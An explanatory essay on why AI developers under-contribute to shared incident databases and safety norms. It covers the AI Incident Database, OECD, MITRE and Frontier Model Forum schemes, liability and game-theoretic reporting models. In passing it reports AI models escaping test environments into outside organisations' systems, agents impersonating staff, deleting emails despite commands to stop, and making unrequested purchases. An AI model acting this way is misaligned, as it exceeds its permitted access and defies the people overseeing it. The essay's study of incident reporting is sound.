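# Who sustains shared AI safety norms and incident databases: developer incentives and free-riding

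## What do AI developers share, and how can one benefit without contributing?

Companies that develop large AI models compete for customers but rely on some of the same safety knowledge and the same public goodwill. When one company publishes how its model failed, the others can check their own models for the same fault. When most companies test a model before releasing it, customers and governments have less reason to distrust any of them. Safety knowledge or practice that benefits many developers in this way is a *shared baseline*. Sustaining it requires someone to spend staff time or money, or to accept delay or embarrassment. A developer that benefits without taking on a share of that burden is *free-riding*.

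On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source models and datasets. Its competitor Anthropic then searched its own records for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. Across six of those runs, models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three outside organisations. The earliest case dated from April. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments it was using.

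Anthropic published its account on 30 July and urged other developers to run similar reviews, since any developer that uses outside test environments could have the same open connection without knowing it. It could probably have stayed silent, because neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed anything. Meta and Google soon made comparable admissions, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* (2026).

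OpenAI took the embarrassment of disclosing first, and Anthropic got much of the benefit. Within two days of starting to look, Anthropic found intrusions that it had missed for about three months. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software vulnerability, whereas Claude had used a connection that people had left open, so OpenAI's disclosure mostly gave Anthropic a reason to look.

### Incident databases and deployment norms

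An incident database collects such accounts in one place, so developers don't have to follow each announcement as it comes out. One example is the AI Incident Database, a public website modeled on aviation's accident archives.

In aviation, according to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”*, an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident only raises the risk of an accident, as when a small cockpit fire breaks out and the crew quickly puts it out. Writers on AI more often reserve "incident" for actual harm. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations, and uses "flaw" for the much wider class of conditions that could let a system break a safety or security policy. Below, an *incident* is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction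 caused harm, and a *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

The other kind of shared baseline is a *deployment norm*, a common expectation about what a developer does before and after releasing a model. One example is publishing a system card, a document that describes a new model and the tests its developer ran on it. Anthropic's card for its Mythos 5 model included two benchmarks of how well a model finds new software vulnerabilities. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), though evidence on whether they work in the long term is limited.

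### Who can be kept out, and what can be used up

Economists call something a *public good* if nobody can be kept from using it and one party's use leaves no less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, March 2025), a paper from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative and partner institutions, gives a stable climate as an example. Use doesn't deplete a *club good* either, but its members can exclude others, as with satellite networks or academic journals. A *shared resource* is something that many parties rely on and any of them can damage. The textbook case is ocean fish stocks, which are open to everyone but shrink when overused.

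Damage of that sort is an *externality*, a harm or benefit that falls on someone other than the party that causes it. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) describes one that AI developers cause. They train their models on writing, software and reference works that the public has put online. Those models can then flood the internet with cheap text of doubtful quality, and people who ask a chatbot their questions stop visiting sites such as Stack Exchange, which lose advertising revenue. The developers thus degrade a resource they all depend on, while each bears only part of the harm. An externality can also be a benefit, as OpenAI's disclosure in July was for Anthropic.

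Free-riding can arise when a contribution also benefits those who didn't make it. *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*, a philosopher's article in Clemson News, traces it to situations in which a group would gain if everyone took some action, but each member would gain by not taking it. Suppose, for illustration, that writing up a failure costs a developer 5, counting staff time and bad press, and that the write-up is worth 2 to each of ten developers, including its author. The industry gains 20 in total at a cost of 5, but the author loses 3 on balance, so it keeps quiet, as does every other developer in the same position. In general, if a contribution costs $c$ and brings each of $n$ developers a benefit $b$, the problem arises whenever $b < c < nb$.

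The table applies the economists' two tests to four things that AI developers share or could share.

| | Can anyone shut outsiders out? | Does it run down? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public incident database | No | No | Public good |
| Members-only exchange | Yes, the members can | No | Club good |
| Reports that a regulator holds | Yes, the regulator can | No | Like a club good, until the regulator publishes |
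| The industry's reputation | No | Yes, through misconduct | Shared resource |

A public database invites free-riding because any developer can read it without contributing. Reading an entry doesn't use it up, so the harm comes from incidents that go unreported. The database's usefulness also depends on whether anyone acts on its entries, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to a visible response or correction.

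A **members-only exchange** can keep free-riders out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs one. Its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities in models, threats from people trying to access or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they learn only for safety and security purposes, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards). By the Forum's own assessment, the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member firms.

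Excluding outsiders means that fewer developers learn from the shared information. The six members do not include xAI or any Chinese developer, though the Forum plans to extend the arrangement to other companies. Exclusion can also raise legal questions, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* advises companies to assess the exclusionary effects of any safety collaboration. A membership rule also does not prevent free-riding by members. The agreement is voluntary, and the Forum's description of it mentions no minimum contribution, so a member could presumably receive a lot of information while sharing little.

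Other developers learn from a company's reports to a regulator only if the regulator passes something on. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that agencies could have the power to share anonymised findings when other developers would benefit. Without such sharing, competitors may repeat a mistake that the company was required to report to the government.

Near misses are likely to go unreported to regulators. The Forum argues that many of them fall below any sensible threshold for compulsory reporting and belong in voluntary channels. Its members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in a high threshold. But Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made a similar point in October 2026 when he proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. He said near misses may not trigger existing reporting duties but can still hold lessons for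 everyone. A public database is of little help here, because events that harmed nobody seldom reach the news.

Some designs combine club goods and public goods. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a proposed exchange called SAFE, whose members would send it a confidential report within four business days and publish a factual account within 30 days "when appropriate". The information would start as a club good, and some of it would become a public good when published.

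The **industry's reputation** differs from the other three because, although developers can all benefit from public trust without using it up, an accident at one careless company can ruin it for everybody. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, expects an AI accident comparable to Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania, to damage the whole industry's standing. If so, reputation behaves like a *weakest-link good*, whose level depends on the smallest contribution. The comparison assumes that the public will not distinguish careful developers from careless ones. If customers can tell them apart, some of the damage stays with the company that caused it, and each company has more reason of its own to take care.

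### Three ways of not contributing

A developer can fail to contribute by withholding its incidents, by leaving others to pay for upkeep, or by breaking a norm that its competitors follow. A company may do only one of these, and each has a different remedy.

Withholding information is the easiest way to free-ride and the hardest to detect. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that each developer has detailed logs of failures, but only for its own systems. Academic groups and nonprofits look across the whole industry, but they rely on public information, which is biased and short on detail. So nobody has a record that is both detailed and industry-wide, and only developers could supply the missing detail.

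Developers also tend not to share the reports they receive from outsiders. Longpre and colleagues surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, belonging to developers, security organisations and databases. Eight had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but recipients did not pass reports on by default. The problem is worst for what the paper calls universal flaws, which can affect many companies' models at once. A researcher who finds one has to notify every affected developer separately, using forms with 7 to 53 fields.

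Selfishness is not the only reason companies withhold information. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies share less when they fear that a regulator will penalise them, a competitor will gain an advantage or somebody will sue. These fears are the argument for a *safe harbour*, a legal rule that protects a party from penalty or liability for what it reports.

Maintaining a shared database costs money beyond the expense of reporting to it. Someone has to check submissions, decide what counts as an incident and keep the software running. Blomquist and colleagues note that shared safety tools, unlike natural commons, "require active maintenance". The AI Incident Database has a growing rulebook for its editors and a "Donate" button on its website. A developer could report all its failures and leave donors to fund the maintenance, or it could donate a large sum and report nothing. The invented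 figures above exclude maintenance because they count only the expense of writing the report.

Breaking a norm can bring a commercial gain as well as a saving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that developers who delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. A developer that skips the tests gets to market sooner and still benefits from the trust that others' testing has earned. Outsiders can notice some breaches, such as a model released without a system card, more easily than an unreported incident. Withholding a report leaves the existing record no worse, but a visible breach can cause a norm to unravel. This is because many people and firms practise *conditional cooperation*, meaning that they contribute only as long as they see others contributing.

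### Is AI safety a public good at all?

In September 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists at a Venice meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety declared that the world needed to recognise AI safety as a global public good. Blomquist and colleagues take the idea seriously. They think markets may supply too little safety, because a company pays the full cost of its safety measures and captures only part of the benefit. They also give several reasons to be wary of calling AI safety a global public good.

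The phrase may dilute responsibility. A small number of companies and states can do most of the safety work, and they have an excuse to do less if safety is everyone's job. Companies may also invest less in safety research if everyone expects them to give the results away. Both worries are about the effects of adopting the phrase, and neither shows that it is wrong. The worry about investment is the free-rider problem again, and it would hardly arise if safety research were an ordinary private good.

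The more fundamental objection is that many safety advances also make models more capable. A better understanding of a model's inner workings, for example, can improve oversight but can also help build a more powerful system. A developer then has a commercial reason to keep the advance secret, and its government may have a military one. Knowledge that its owner can profit from hiding is not, in practice, open to all. The people, computing power and money needed for the research are also scarce, so a company that hires a researcher leaves one fewer for the others.

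So the label fits only some parts of AI safety. AI Impacts (2016) had already proposed breaking the development of friendly AI into components, each of which might be a different type of good. Blomquist and colleagues count testing protocols, documentation standards and incident response procedures among the parts clearly separable from capabilities work. Most incident reports probably belong with them, since an account of a badly configured test environment would do little to help a competitor build a stronger model. A working jailbreak is a harder case, because publishing it would also give it to attackers. For sensitive details, Blomquist and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries or selective disclosure, which makes the information a club good again.

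## Who fills and pays for AI incident databases, and why do developers mostly stay out?

A write-up of a failure helps other developers only if they can find it. Four schemes collect such write-ups for AI. The AI Incident Database and a news monitor at the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, are open to everyone and draw almost entirely on public sources. The other two schemes take reports from companies and restrict who may see them. They are an exchange at MITRE, an American not-for-profit research organisation, and an agreement among the six member companies of the Frontier Model Forum.

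### How the AI Incident Database gets its records

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning safety researcher, started the AI Incident Database in late 2018, when companies were repeating one another's mistakes because nobody kept a common record. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society groups together, helped him at first, and the site opened to the public in November 2020. The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it, with McGregor as executive director. The database lists two professors and a specialist in testing AI as voting board members, and none of the three holds a position at a large AI developer.

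Anyone can submit a link to a news article or other report. The link waits in a queue until an editor decides whether it describes a new incident or one already on file. A robotaxi crash covered by ten newspapers is one incident with ten reports. The editor gives each new incident a number, a date, a title and searchable labels, such as the companies involved. Titles often use "reportedly" and "allegedly", presumably because the editors can seldom confirm what happened. Incident 1510, for instance, is titled "Meta AI Support Bot Reportedly Enabled Takeovers of High-Profile Instagram Accounts".

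All this takes a lot of labour. McGregor (2026) wrote in *Funding the AIID* that the team had annotated more than 5,000 reports by hand. By mid-November 2026, the incident numbers on the AI Incident Database's home page had reached 1828. The site names only two current incident editors, McGregor and Daniel Atherton.

The editors also find most of the material themselves. The site's leaderboard credits Atherton with 902 new incidents and Khoa Lam, a former data editor, with 93, which together make up more than half of all incident numbers up to November 2026. "Anonymous" is second on the leaderboard, with 156.

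Because submitters can stay anonymous, nobody outside the project can count the incidents developers have sent in. The site thanks a few prolific contributors with ties to large developers, including one at Google and one formerly at Microsoft. But it credits them as individuals, and nothing suggests they were reporting their own employers' failures. Even if developers had sent in all 156 anonymous incidents, which is very unlikely, that would be about a sixth of Atherton's total.

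McGregor reports that the database had more than 400,000 active users in 2025, and he names central banks, corporations and compliance startups among those who rely on its data. In November 2025 alone, its servers sent out enough data to copy the whole database nearly 80,000 times. Traffic then outgrew the free hosting allowance, so the host's costs jumped in December.

Research funders and donors have paid for much of the work. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, recommended $100,000 for maintaining the database, and the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the nonprofit UL Research Institutes, supplies engineers and other support. McGregor doubts that philanthropy suits routine maintenance. In January 2026 he turned instead to companies that sell governance, risk and compliance services, with Trustible leading a one-year sponsorship trial. Unlike other users, sponsors get a say in how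 the database develops and early, guaranteed access to its data.

Some compliance companies were already benefiting from the database without paying for it. McGregor found that a Google search for its web address brought up a full page of companies that had bought ads against that search, and he suggested that they sponsor the database directly. His appeal doesn't single out AI developers, which makes commercial sense because a compliance company wins customers when people learn about AI failures, while a developer may learn something useful from the record but also gets bad publicity from it.

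### How the OECD, MITRE and the Forum differ

The OECD has automated most of what Atherton does by hand. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily feed from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups them by event. About 1,000 of these events a day relate to AI. A small OpenAI model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The larger model then classifies each article separately, and the event takes the label most of its articles received. Another model writes the title and summary from three articles in highly ranked outlets.

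The OECD's monitor, which the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supports, listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards by December 2026, more than ten times the highest number in the AI Incident Database. An "incident" involves actual harm, including violations of legal rights, while a "hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, a somewhat broader category than a near miss. The monitor draws on news articles, which the OECD does not verify. When the OECD set out its method, it was still developing a way for anyone to submit a report directly, so developers appeared in the monitor only as subjects of the news.

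MITRE opened its incident exchange in October 2024. Organisations that describe incidents in their own systems can join the group that receives anonymised data about everybody else's, IT Brew (2024) reported. This addresses free-riding directly, because a company has to contribute before it can read anything. Sixteen organisations supported the wider programme in 2024, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025), the part of MITRE that runs it. MITRE's named partners include Microsoft and Intel, but also JPMorgan Chase, Standard Chartered and Verizon Business, which mostly use AI rather than build large models. Because MITRE strips out identities and limits access, outsiders can't tell how many reports come from AI developers.

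In October 2023 the Forum's four founders announced, in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), that they were developing a process for telling one another about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. They did not sign the agreement until 17 months later, with Amazon and Meta, after company lawyers helped define what they could share and what legal protection they needed. To join the Forum, a company must show "clear intentions to contribute", a weaker condition than MITRE's, which requires an actual report. The Forum's public updates give no figures for how much members have shared and do not name the members that shared it.

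| Scheme | Who supplies reports | Who can read them | Who pays | Can outsiders count developers' contributions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Mostly its own editors, from public reports; anyone may submit | Everyone | Grants, donations, a research institute; now seeking compliance companies as sponsors | No, because submitters can be anonymous |
| OECD monitor | News outlets, through an automated feed | Everyone, as machine-written summaries | The OECD, with a foundation's support | Developers had no direct way to submit when the OECD described its method |
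| MITRE exchange | Organisations that have had an incident | Contributors, in anonymised form | Member organisations of a MITRE centre | No, because MITRE removes identities |
| Frontier Model Forum exchange | Six member companies | The same six companies; the public gets general updates | Industry | No, because the Forum gives no figures |

Developers do spend money on shared safety work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $2 million for fiscal 2024 and $3 million for fiscal 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also joined several philanthropists in a $12 million fund for outside research. One of its grants paid for a 322-question test of whether a model can help with troubleshooting in virology, which academics and regulators can also use. Salaries for a few incident editors would be small by comparison, so cost alone can't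 explain why developers contribute so little to the public record.

### Liability and the written record

McGregor had always expected companies and governments to collect incidents themselves and pool them, which is why he put "Collaborative" in the organisation's name. In June 2026, eight years into the project, he wrote in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) that this federation "has not materialized in the way we hoped".

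His explanation for companies starts from tort law, under which people who sue for compensation must show that they were harmed. An incident record documents a harm and, if the engineers have done their job, its cause. In an American lawsuit each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process known as discovery, so a candid record could become the plaintiff's best evidence. The people who understand a failure best would write the most damaging records, so their employer has the most reason to stop them.

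The legal risk to developers has been rising. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits pending the outcome. McGregor also points to a settlement by Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide, and to a growing number of product liability suits against OpenAI. He thinks courts are starting to treat software as a product that can be defective, like a car or a toaster.

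Governments collect reports of air accidents and adverse drug reactions, but McGregor argues that powerful companies would fight a similar public record of AI harms because it would increase their liabilities. The US consumer safety agency's power to collect and publish data on dangerous products was hard-won and remains contested. EU and California rules require reports of only the most serious or safety-critical AI incidents.

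The explanation is plausible, but it rests mostly on McGregor's judgement. He doesn't name a company whose lawyers told it to stop keeping records, and he doesn't claim that internal incident files decided the March trial. Others, including the Frontier Model Forum, report the same fear. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that a national incident database could invite litigation (*Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, 2025). Neither the Forum nor Thierer, who is wary of broad disclosure mandates, is neutral, but McGregor reached the same conclusion even though he wants more reporting.

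One difficulty for his account is that companies already keep user complaints, bug reports and notes on flaws in their models, which McGregor calls "incident analogues". A plaintiff could presumably demand those as well. An incident record also links a particular fault to a particular injury and provides proof that the company knew about both. So the fear of discovery probably doesn't stop companies from collecting this information, but it gives them a reason to avoid linking faults to injuries. Unfortunately, other developers would learn the most from records that make that link.

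Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national database, thinks legal risk is instead a reason for companies to take part in incident monitoring. She told Bloomberg Government that companies in court have to show they acted reasonably, and that a company that took part and made improvements has evidence that it did. That is right for a company that fixed the fault, but one that recorded a fault and left it in place would have documented its own negligence. Since nobody knows when the record is written whether the company will fix the fault, a cautious lawyer might well prefer no record at all.

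Near misses are a partial test of whether liability alone explains why companies stay quiet. Before the summer of 2026 companies published few of them, even though nobody can claim damages for an event that hurt no one. Liability may still play a part, because an old near miss could help a later plaintiff prove that the company knew of the danger. But that risk is smaller and more remote than the risk from an actual injury, so companies must also have other reasons for not publishing.

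McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn each one into an engineering requirement without adding to the company's liability. He is working with an organisation called Arcadia Impact on how to do this. If it succeeds, companies will learn more from their own failures, but their competitors will learn nothing unless somebody shares the requirement. Sharing the requirement might be easier than sharing the incident, because a rule such as "Block internet access in test environments by default" is useful to every developer and doesn't mention that anyone's systems were breached.

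### Flaws are easier to report than harms

McGregor contrasts reporting harms with reporting software vulnerabilities, which is much better established. MITRE runs CVE, a public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability a standard reference number. An entry describes a flaw in a product and needn't mention any victim. Governments and companies broadly accept that publishing these entries helps them both, because users can then protect themselves.

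The exchanges for AI seem to fit this pattern. MITRE modelled its AI incident portal on cybersecurity reporting, including the data format. In the Forum's agreement, developers agreed to tell one another how attackers might abuse their models, but not how the models have hurt their customers. A report of a chatbot that worsened a user's delusions, for example, would have no obvious place in the agreement, although such cases have led to lawsuits.

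It is hard to know how much of this is due to the security framing, because both exchanges are also confidential. Companies might be just as willing to share accounts of harm if only a small circle could read them. CVE is better evidence for McGregor's view because it works in public, but software companies have another reason to cooperate with it. Outside researchers find many of the vulnerabilities and intend to publish them, so a company that stays silent may gain nothing and lose the chance to prepare a fix.

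Companies also report security problems poorly once there are victims. Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake detection company Reality Defender, told Bloomberg Government that when companies don't have to announce a breach, customers may learn of it only when their data turns up on the dark web. The people harmed by a breach can sue, so companies probably find it easier to report a flaw that has not yet hurt anyone, whether or not it concerns security.

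This complicates McGregor's advice that governments begin with AI security incidents and broaden later. He is right that governments have institutions for this work and would meet less political resistance. A bill in Congress, H.R. 9333, takes a similar voluntary approach. But security incidents with victims would raise the same worry about liability, and a security-only register would miss most of what the public database contains. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 by theme. Only 11 fell under AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, compared with 27 under fraud and impersonation, 25 under political manipulation, and 19 under errors in legal filings, journalism and other formal records.

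Complaints and bug reports could fill part of the gap. Bloomberg Government mentions an AI agent that bought eggs for someone who had only asked it to check prices. The company would treat this as a support ticket, and it would enter the public record as an incident only if the customer told a journalist or posted about it. A developer with millions of users must receive many such complaints, and competitors could learn a lot from a monthly count by type that didn't describe anyone's injury. McGregor considers complaint and bug reporting underdeveloped in policy, and none of the four schemes collects these reports systematically.

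### Other reasons to stay quiet

A company that reports its failures honestly can look worse than one that hides them. If one developer submitted all its failures and its competitors submitted none, it would have by far the longest list. At least six of the incident titles from May to July 2026 name Waymo, the robotaxi company. Atherton warns that such clusters do not measure how often a company causes harm, because they partly reflect what he happened to be researching, but not every reader will see the warning.

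McGregor makes nearly the reverse point about the industry as a whole. He told Bloomberg Government that without good statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm caused by the least responsible one. Both points can be true. Careful companies would gain if everyone reported, since they could then prove they were careful, but the first company to report faces embarrassment before there are other companies' reports to compare with its own.

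Reporting also takes time from the engineers who know the system well enough to find the cause of a failure, and just after an incident they are busy containing it. The Forum complains that deadlines often assume this analysis is already complete, which leads to unreliable reports or unrealistic burdens. Thierer adds that a sweeping requirement could produce a lot of information of little use. These are reasonable objections to short deadlines and broad definitions, but they apply less to a voluntary database that lets a company write up a failure months later.

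Companies may want to withhold some details of an incident because they are dangerous or valuable. A working jailbreak could be misused, and an account of a training failure may reveal how a company trains its models. The Forum built legal and technical protections for intellectual property into its exchange, and it plans to share with the wider safety community some tools that it considers too sensitive to publish. These concerns don't explain why companies would withhold the whole event, since they could describe what went wrong and leave out the working exploit.

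Competition law is another worry, because regulators can be suspicious of rivals who exchange information. Meserole, who directs the Forum, asked Congress in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain information that a company had volunteered to the government. The Forum's brief warns that if joining an exchange can trigger a duty to report to a regulator, companies "will rationally limit what they share".

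### What the press doesn't see

Since companies contribute so little, the public record depends on what reporters and other outsiders notice. Atherton's roundup shows how much it also depends on one editor's curiosity. Fake videos around Kosovo's 2026 election led him to search back through the local press, and he added more than a dozen incidents from that small country. Other countries may have just as many cases that no editor has looked for, so these additions aren't evidence that Kosovo became a centre of AI misuse.

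The OECD's monitor has a wider reach but similar biases. It starts from the stories its news service picks up, and its summaries come from prominent outlets. The OECD paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* presents its findings as patterns in media coverage, with attention rising for some themes and falling for others. Bloomberg Government, citing the monitor, reported that AI incidents rose almost 50 percent between April and October 2025, while the OECD says on its website that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. These statements can both be correct if AI coverage grew even faster than incidents. Neither gives the number of failures for a given amount of use, whereas aviation authorities can calculate accidents per mile flown because they also know about uneventful flights.

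Press reports also rarely explain what caused an incident. A journalist can establish that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but usually not which training change or missing safeguard led to it. Only the developer can find that out, often weeks later. The OECD's system gathers articles for four days after an event, and anything published later is likely to be recorded as a separate event. A developer's explanation might therefore not be linked to the incident it explains.

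Near misses are the incidents most likely to go unrecorded. Both public schemes accept them, the AI Incident Database as "near harms" and the OECD as hazards, but those that get recorded tend to have had witnesses. Atherton's list includes a Zoox robotaxi that crossed into the opposing lane on a public street and stopped near oncoming traffic. It also includes an agent that tried to delete a Meta safety director's emails despite her commands to stop. A near miss inside a developer's test environment has no outside witnesses. Even when a model breaks into an outside organisation's systems, the organisation may not notice and so may have nothing to tell a journalist. At least two organisations did not notice in Anthropic's case.

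The target of an incident sometimes notices and reports it. In November 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published an account of AI agents that had tried to exploit its website and impersonated staff. Trajectory Labs, a company that builds safety tests, had been running the agents in an evaluation, and the first of the three events took place without Epoch's approval or any warning. The AI Incident Database lists the account as Incident 1828. Epoch did not name the models or their developers because it could not independently verify which were involved. A developer reading the entry can learn that a widely available model behaved this way, but not whether the model was its own.

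## When does it pay a developer to contribute?

If developers reported only once, each would do better to keep quiet whenever the drawbacks of a write-up outweighed its benefits to that developer. But the same few companies build large models year after year. A company that expects to learn from its competitors' future reports has a reason to share its own so that they keep reporting. The strength of that reason depends largely on whether competitors would notice if the company stayed silent.

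### Five developers with one incident each

In an invented example, five developers each have one incident to report. Reporting subtracts 3 from a developer's own payoff, and each report adds 1 to the payoff of all five, including the developer that filed it. The table gives one developer's payoff.

| | It reports | It withholds |
|---|---|---|
| The other four report | 5 − 3 = 2 | 4 |
| The other four withhold | 1 − 3 = −2 | 0 |

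Withholding leaves the developer 2 better off in both rows, because it saves 3 and loses only the 1 it would have gained from its own report. All five therefore withhold and get nothing, although each would have got 2 if all had contributed.

Every developer now has a new incident in each round, and there is no fixed last round. All five report until they catch somebody withholding, and after that nobody ever reports again. They discover a withheld incident with probability $q$, either in the round when it happens or never. Each developer values a benefit in the next round at $\delta$ times the same benefit in the current round. This *discount factor* is close to 1 for a patient company and lower for one that needs results now or may not survive.

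A developer that withholds once gains 2 today. With probability $q$ it also loses the 2 it would have earned in every later round, a loss worth $2\delta + 2\delta^2 + \dots = 2\delta/(1-\delta)$ today. Reporting pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

$$q \cdot \frac{2\delta}{1-\delta} \ge 2, \quad \text{which rearranges to} \quad \delta \ge \frac{1}{1+q}.$$

A developer that plans to withhold in every round until the others catch it faces the same condition.

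If the other companies always discover a withheld incident, reporting continues if the discount factor is at least 0.5. The minimum rises to 0.8 if they discover one in four withheld incidents, and to about 0.95 if they discover one in twenty. Even a perfectly patient company has a discount factor below 0.8 if it thinks there is a one-in-four chance each round that the arrangement will end for an unrelated reason.

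Hidden incidents undermine conditional cooperation. Each one deprives the other developers of a lesson, but the bigger problem is that their threat to stop reporting doesn't deter a developer that expects its silence to go undetected. Lowering the cost of reporting can make up for some of this. If a report cost 2 instead of 3, a developer would gain only 1 by withholding it and would risk losing 3 per round. With $q$ at 0.25, the required discount factor would fall from 0.8 to about 0.57.

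The rule in the example would punish honest mistakes as harshly as deliberate withholding. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on AI agents that misbehave, notes that Anthropic's first scan of its records missed one of four incidents. A competitor that learned of the fourth from someone else could not easily have told whether Anthropic had overlooked it or hidden it. If developers stopped reporting for a few rounds instead of permanently, the exchange could survive such mistakes, but a developer would also lose less by deliberately withholding incidents.

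### How likely is discovery?

Nobody knows $q$ for AI incidents, because nobody can count the incidents that stay hidden. *Deviant Machines* calls these the "dark figure", a term from the study of unreported crime. Outsiders uncover some incidents that were hidden at first. A dataset from Transluce, a research nonprofit, moved the date of the earliest known agent activity back from May to March 2026, and possibly to November 2025. Discovery can evidently take months, and a company that discounts the future heavily will worry less about a late penalty.

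Reporting laws should raise $q$, but only for the events they cover. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to *Deviant Machines*, nearly all the agent incidents it discusses appear to fall outside the law's definition. Deception by a model, for example, counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

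Employees know about incidents that no outsider could find, but reporting them is dangerous. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67 percent of the whistleblowers in its sample. Fear of retaliation was a deterrent in over 40 percent of cases. These people all eventually spoke up, so fear is probably more common among those who stayed silent.

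Companies can also lower $q$ themselves. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites evidence from cyber insurance that companies suppress forensic findings to avoid creating proof of negligence. If AI developers do the same, fear of liability discourages reporting both by making a report more expensive and by leading developers to suppress findings, which makes silence safer.

### Norms that need enough followers

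In the example, even a single report is useful to other developers. But some deployment norms work only if enough companies follow them. For example, a promise to test models before release does little for public trust if half of the industry ignores it. LaCroix and Mohseni (2021) modelled norms of this kind in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*.

They divide a population of 100 into groups of size $N$, with up to 20 people in each. Everybody starts with an endowment of 1, and following the norm costs a share $c$ of it. If the share of followers in a group reaches a critical level $p^*$, the norm succeeds and nobody loses anything further. If it falls short, everybody in the group loses a share $m$ of their endowment with probability $r$. A follower's expected payoff is therefore

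$$1 - c \ \text{ if the norm succeeds, and } \ 1 - rm - c \ \text{ if it fails.}$$

A developer who ignores the norm gets $c$ more than one who follows it, whether or not the group reaches the threshold. The only incentive to follow it is that one more follower may lift the group over the threshold, so following is worthwhile if the chance of that, multiplied by $rm$, exceeds $c$.

Suppose that half of the population follows the norm, the threshold is half the group, and $rm$ is 0.5. In a group of one, a follower always determines whether the group meets the threshold, so following is worthwhile at any cost below 0.5. In a group of five, a follower determines this only if exactly two of the other four also follow. This happens 37.5 percent of the time, so the highest worthwhile cost drops to about 0.19. In a group of twenty, it is about 0.09.

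The people in the model copy one another rather than making this calculation. Two of them meet at random, and one is more likely to adopt the other's behavior if the other has been doing better. Occasionally somebody switches at random. LaCroix and Mohseni then look at where the population spends most of its time. Often almost everybody ignores the norm. In some cases a stable mixture of followers and non-followers is also possible, and the population rarely settles on universal cooperation.

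Lower costs always help, although even a small cost does not guarantee success. A higher risk and worse consequences also help. Only their product matters, so people respond the same way to a rare catastrophe and a frequent minor loss with the same expected size. Smaller groups do better because each member's choice matters more. A lower critical share of followers makes success easier, except at zero, where the norm needs no followers and nobody follows it. If the critical share is very high, the population may hardly ever reach the state in which the norm works, even if that state would be stable.

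Risk in the model means perceived risk, so hidden incidents also do damage by discouraging further reports. A developer that sees only a handful of reports may conclude that serious failures are rare, and will then see less reason to write up its own.

LaCroix and Mohseni recommend starting with small, voluntary groups and asking for few things at once, because people are less likely to accept a long list of demands than any single item on it. For incident reporting, that might mean starting with a few developers who report one class of incident.

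This advice warrants caution for several reasons. The model has no threat of future retaliation and therefore misses one advantage of larger groups. In the reporting example, each developer would have more reports to lose in a group of ten than in a group of five, so the required discount factor would fall from 0.8 to about 0.53 with $q$ still at 0.25. The model also assumes that people who say they will cooperate do so, which leaves out the problem of hidden incidents. LaCroix and Mohseni call their results tentative hypotheses that need empirical evidence, and they offer no data on how AI developers behave.

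### Five things that would make reporting more attractive

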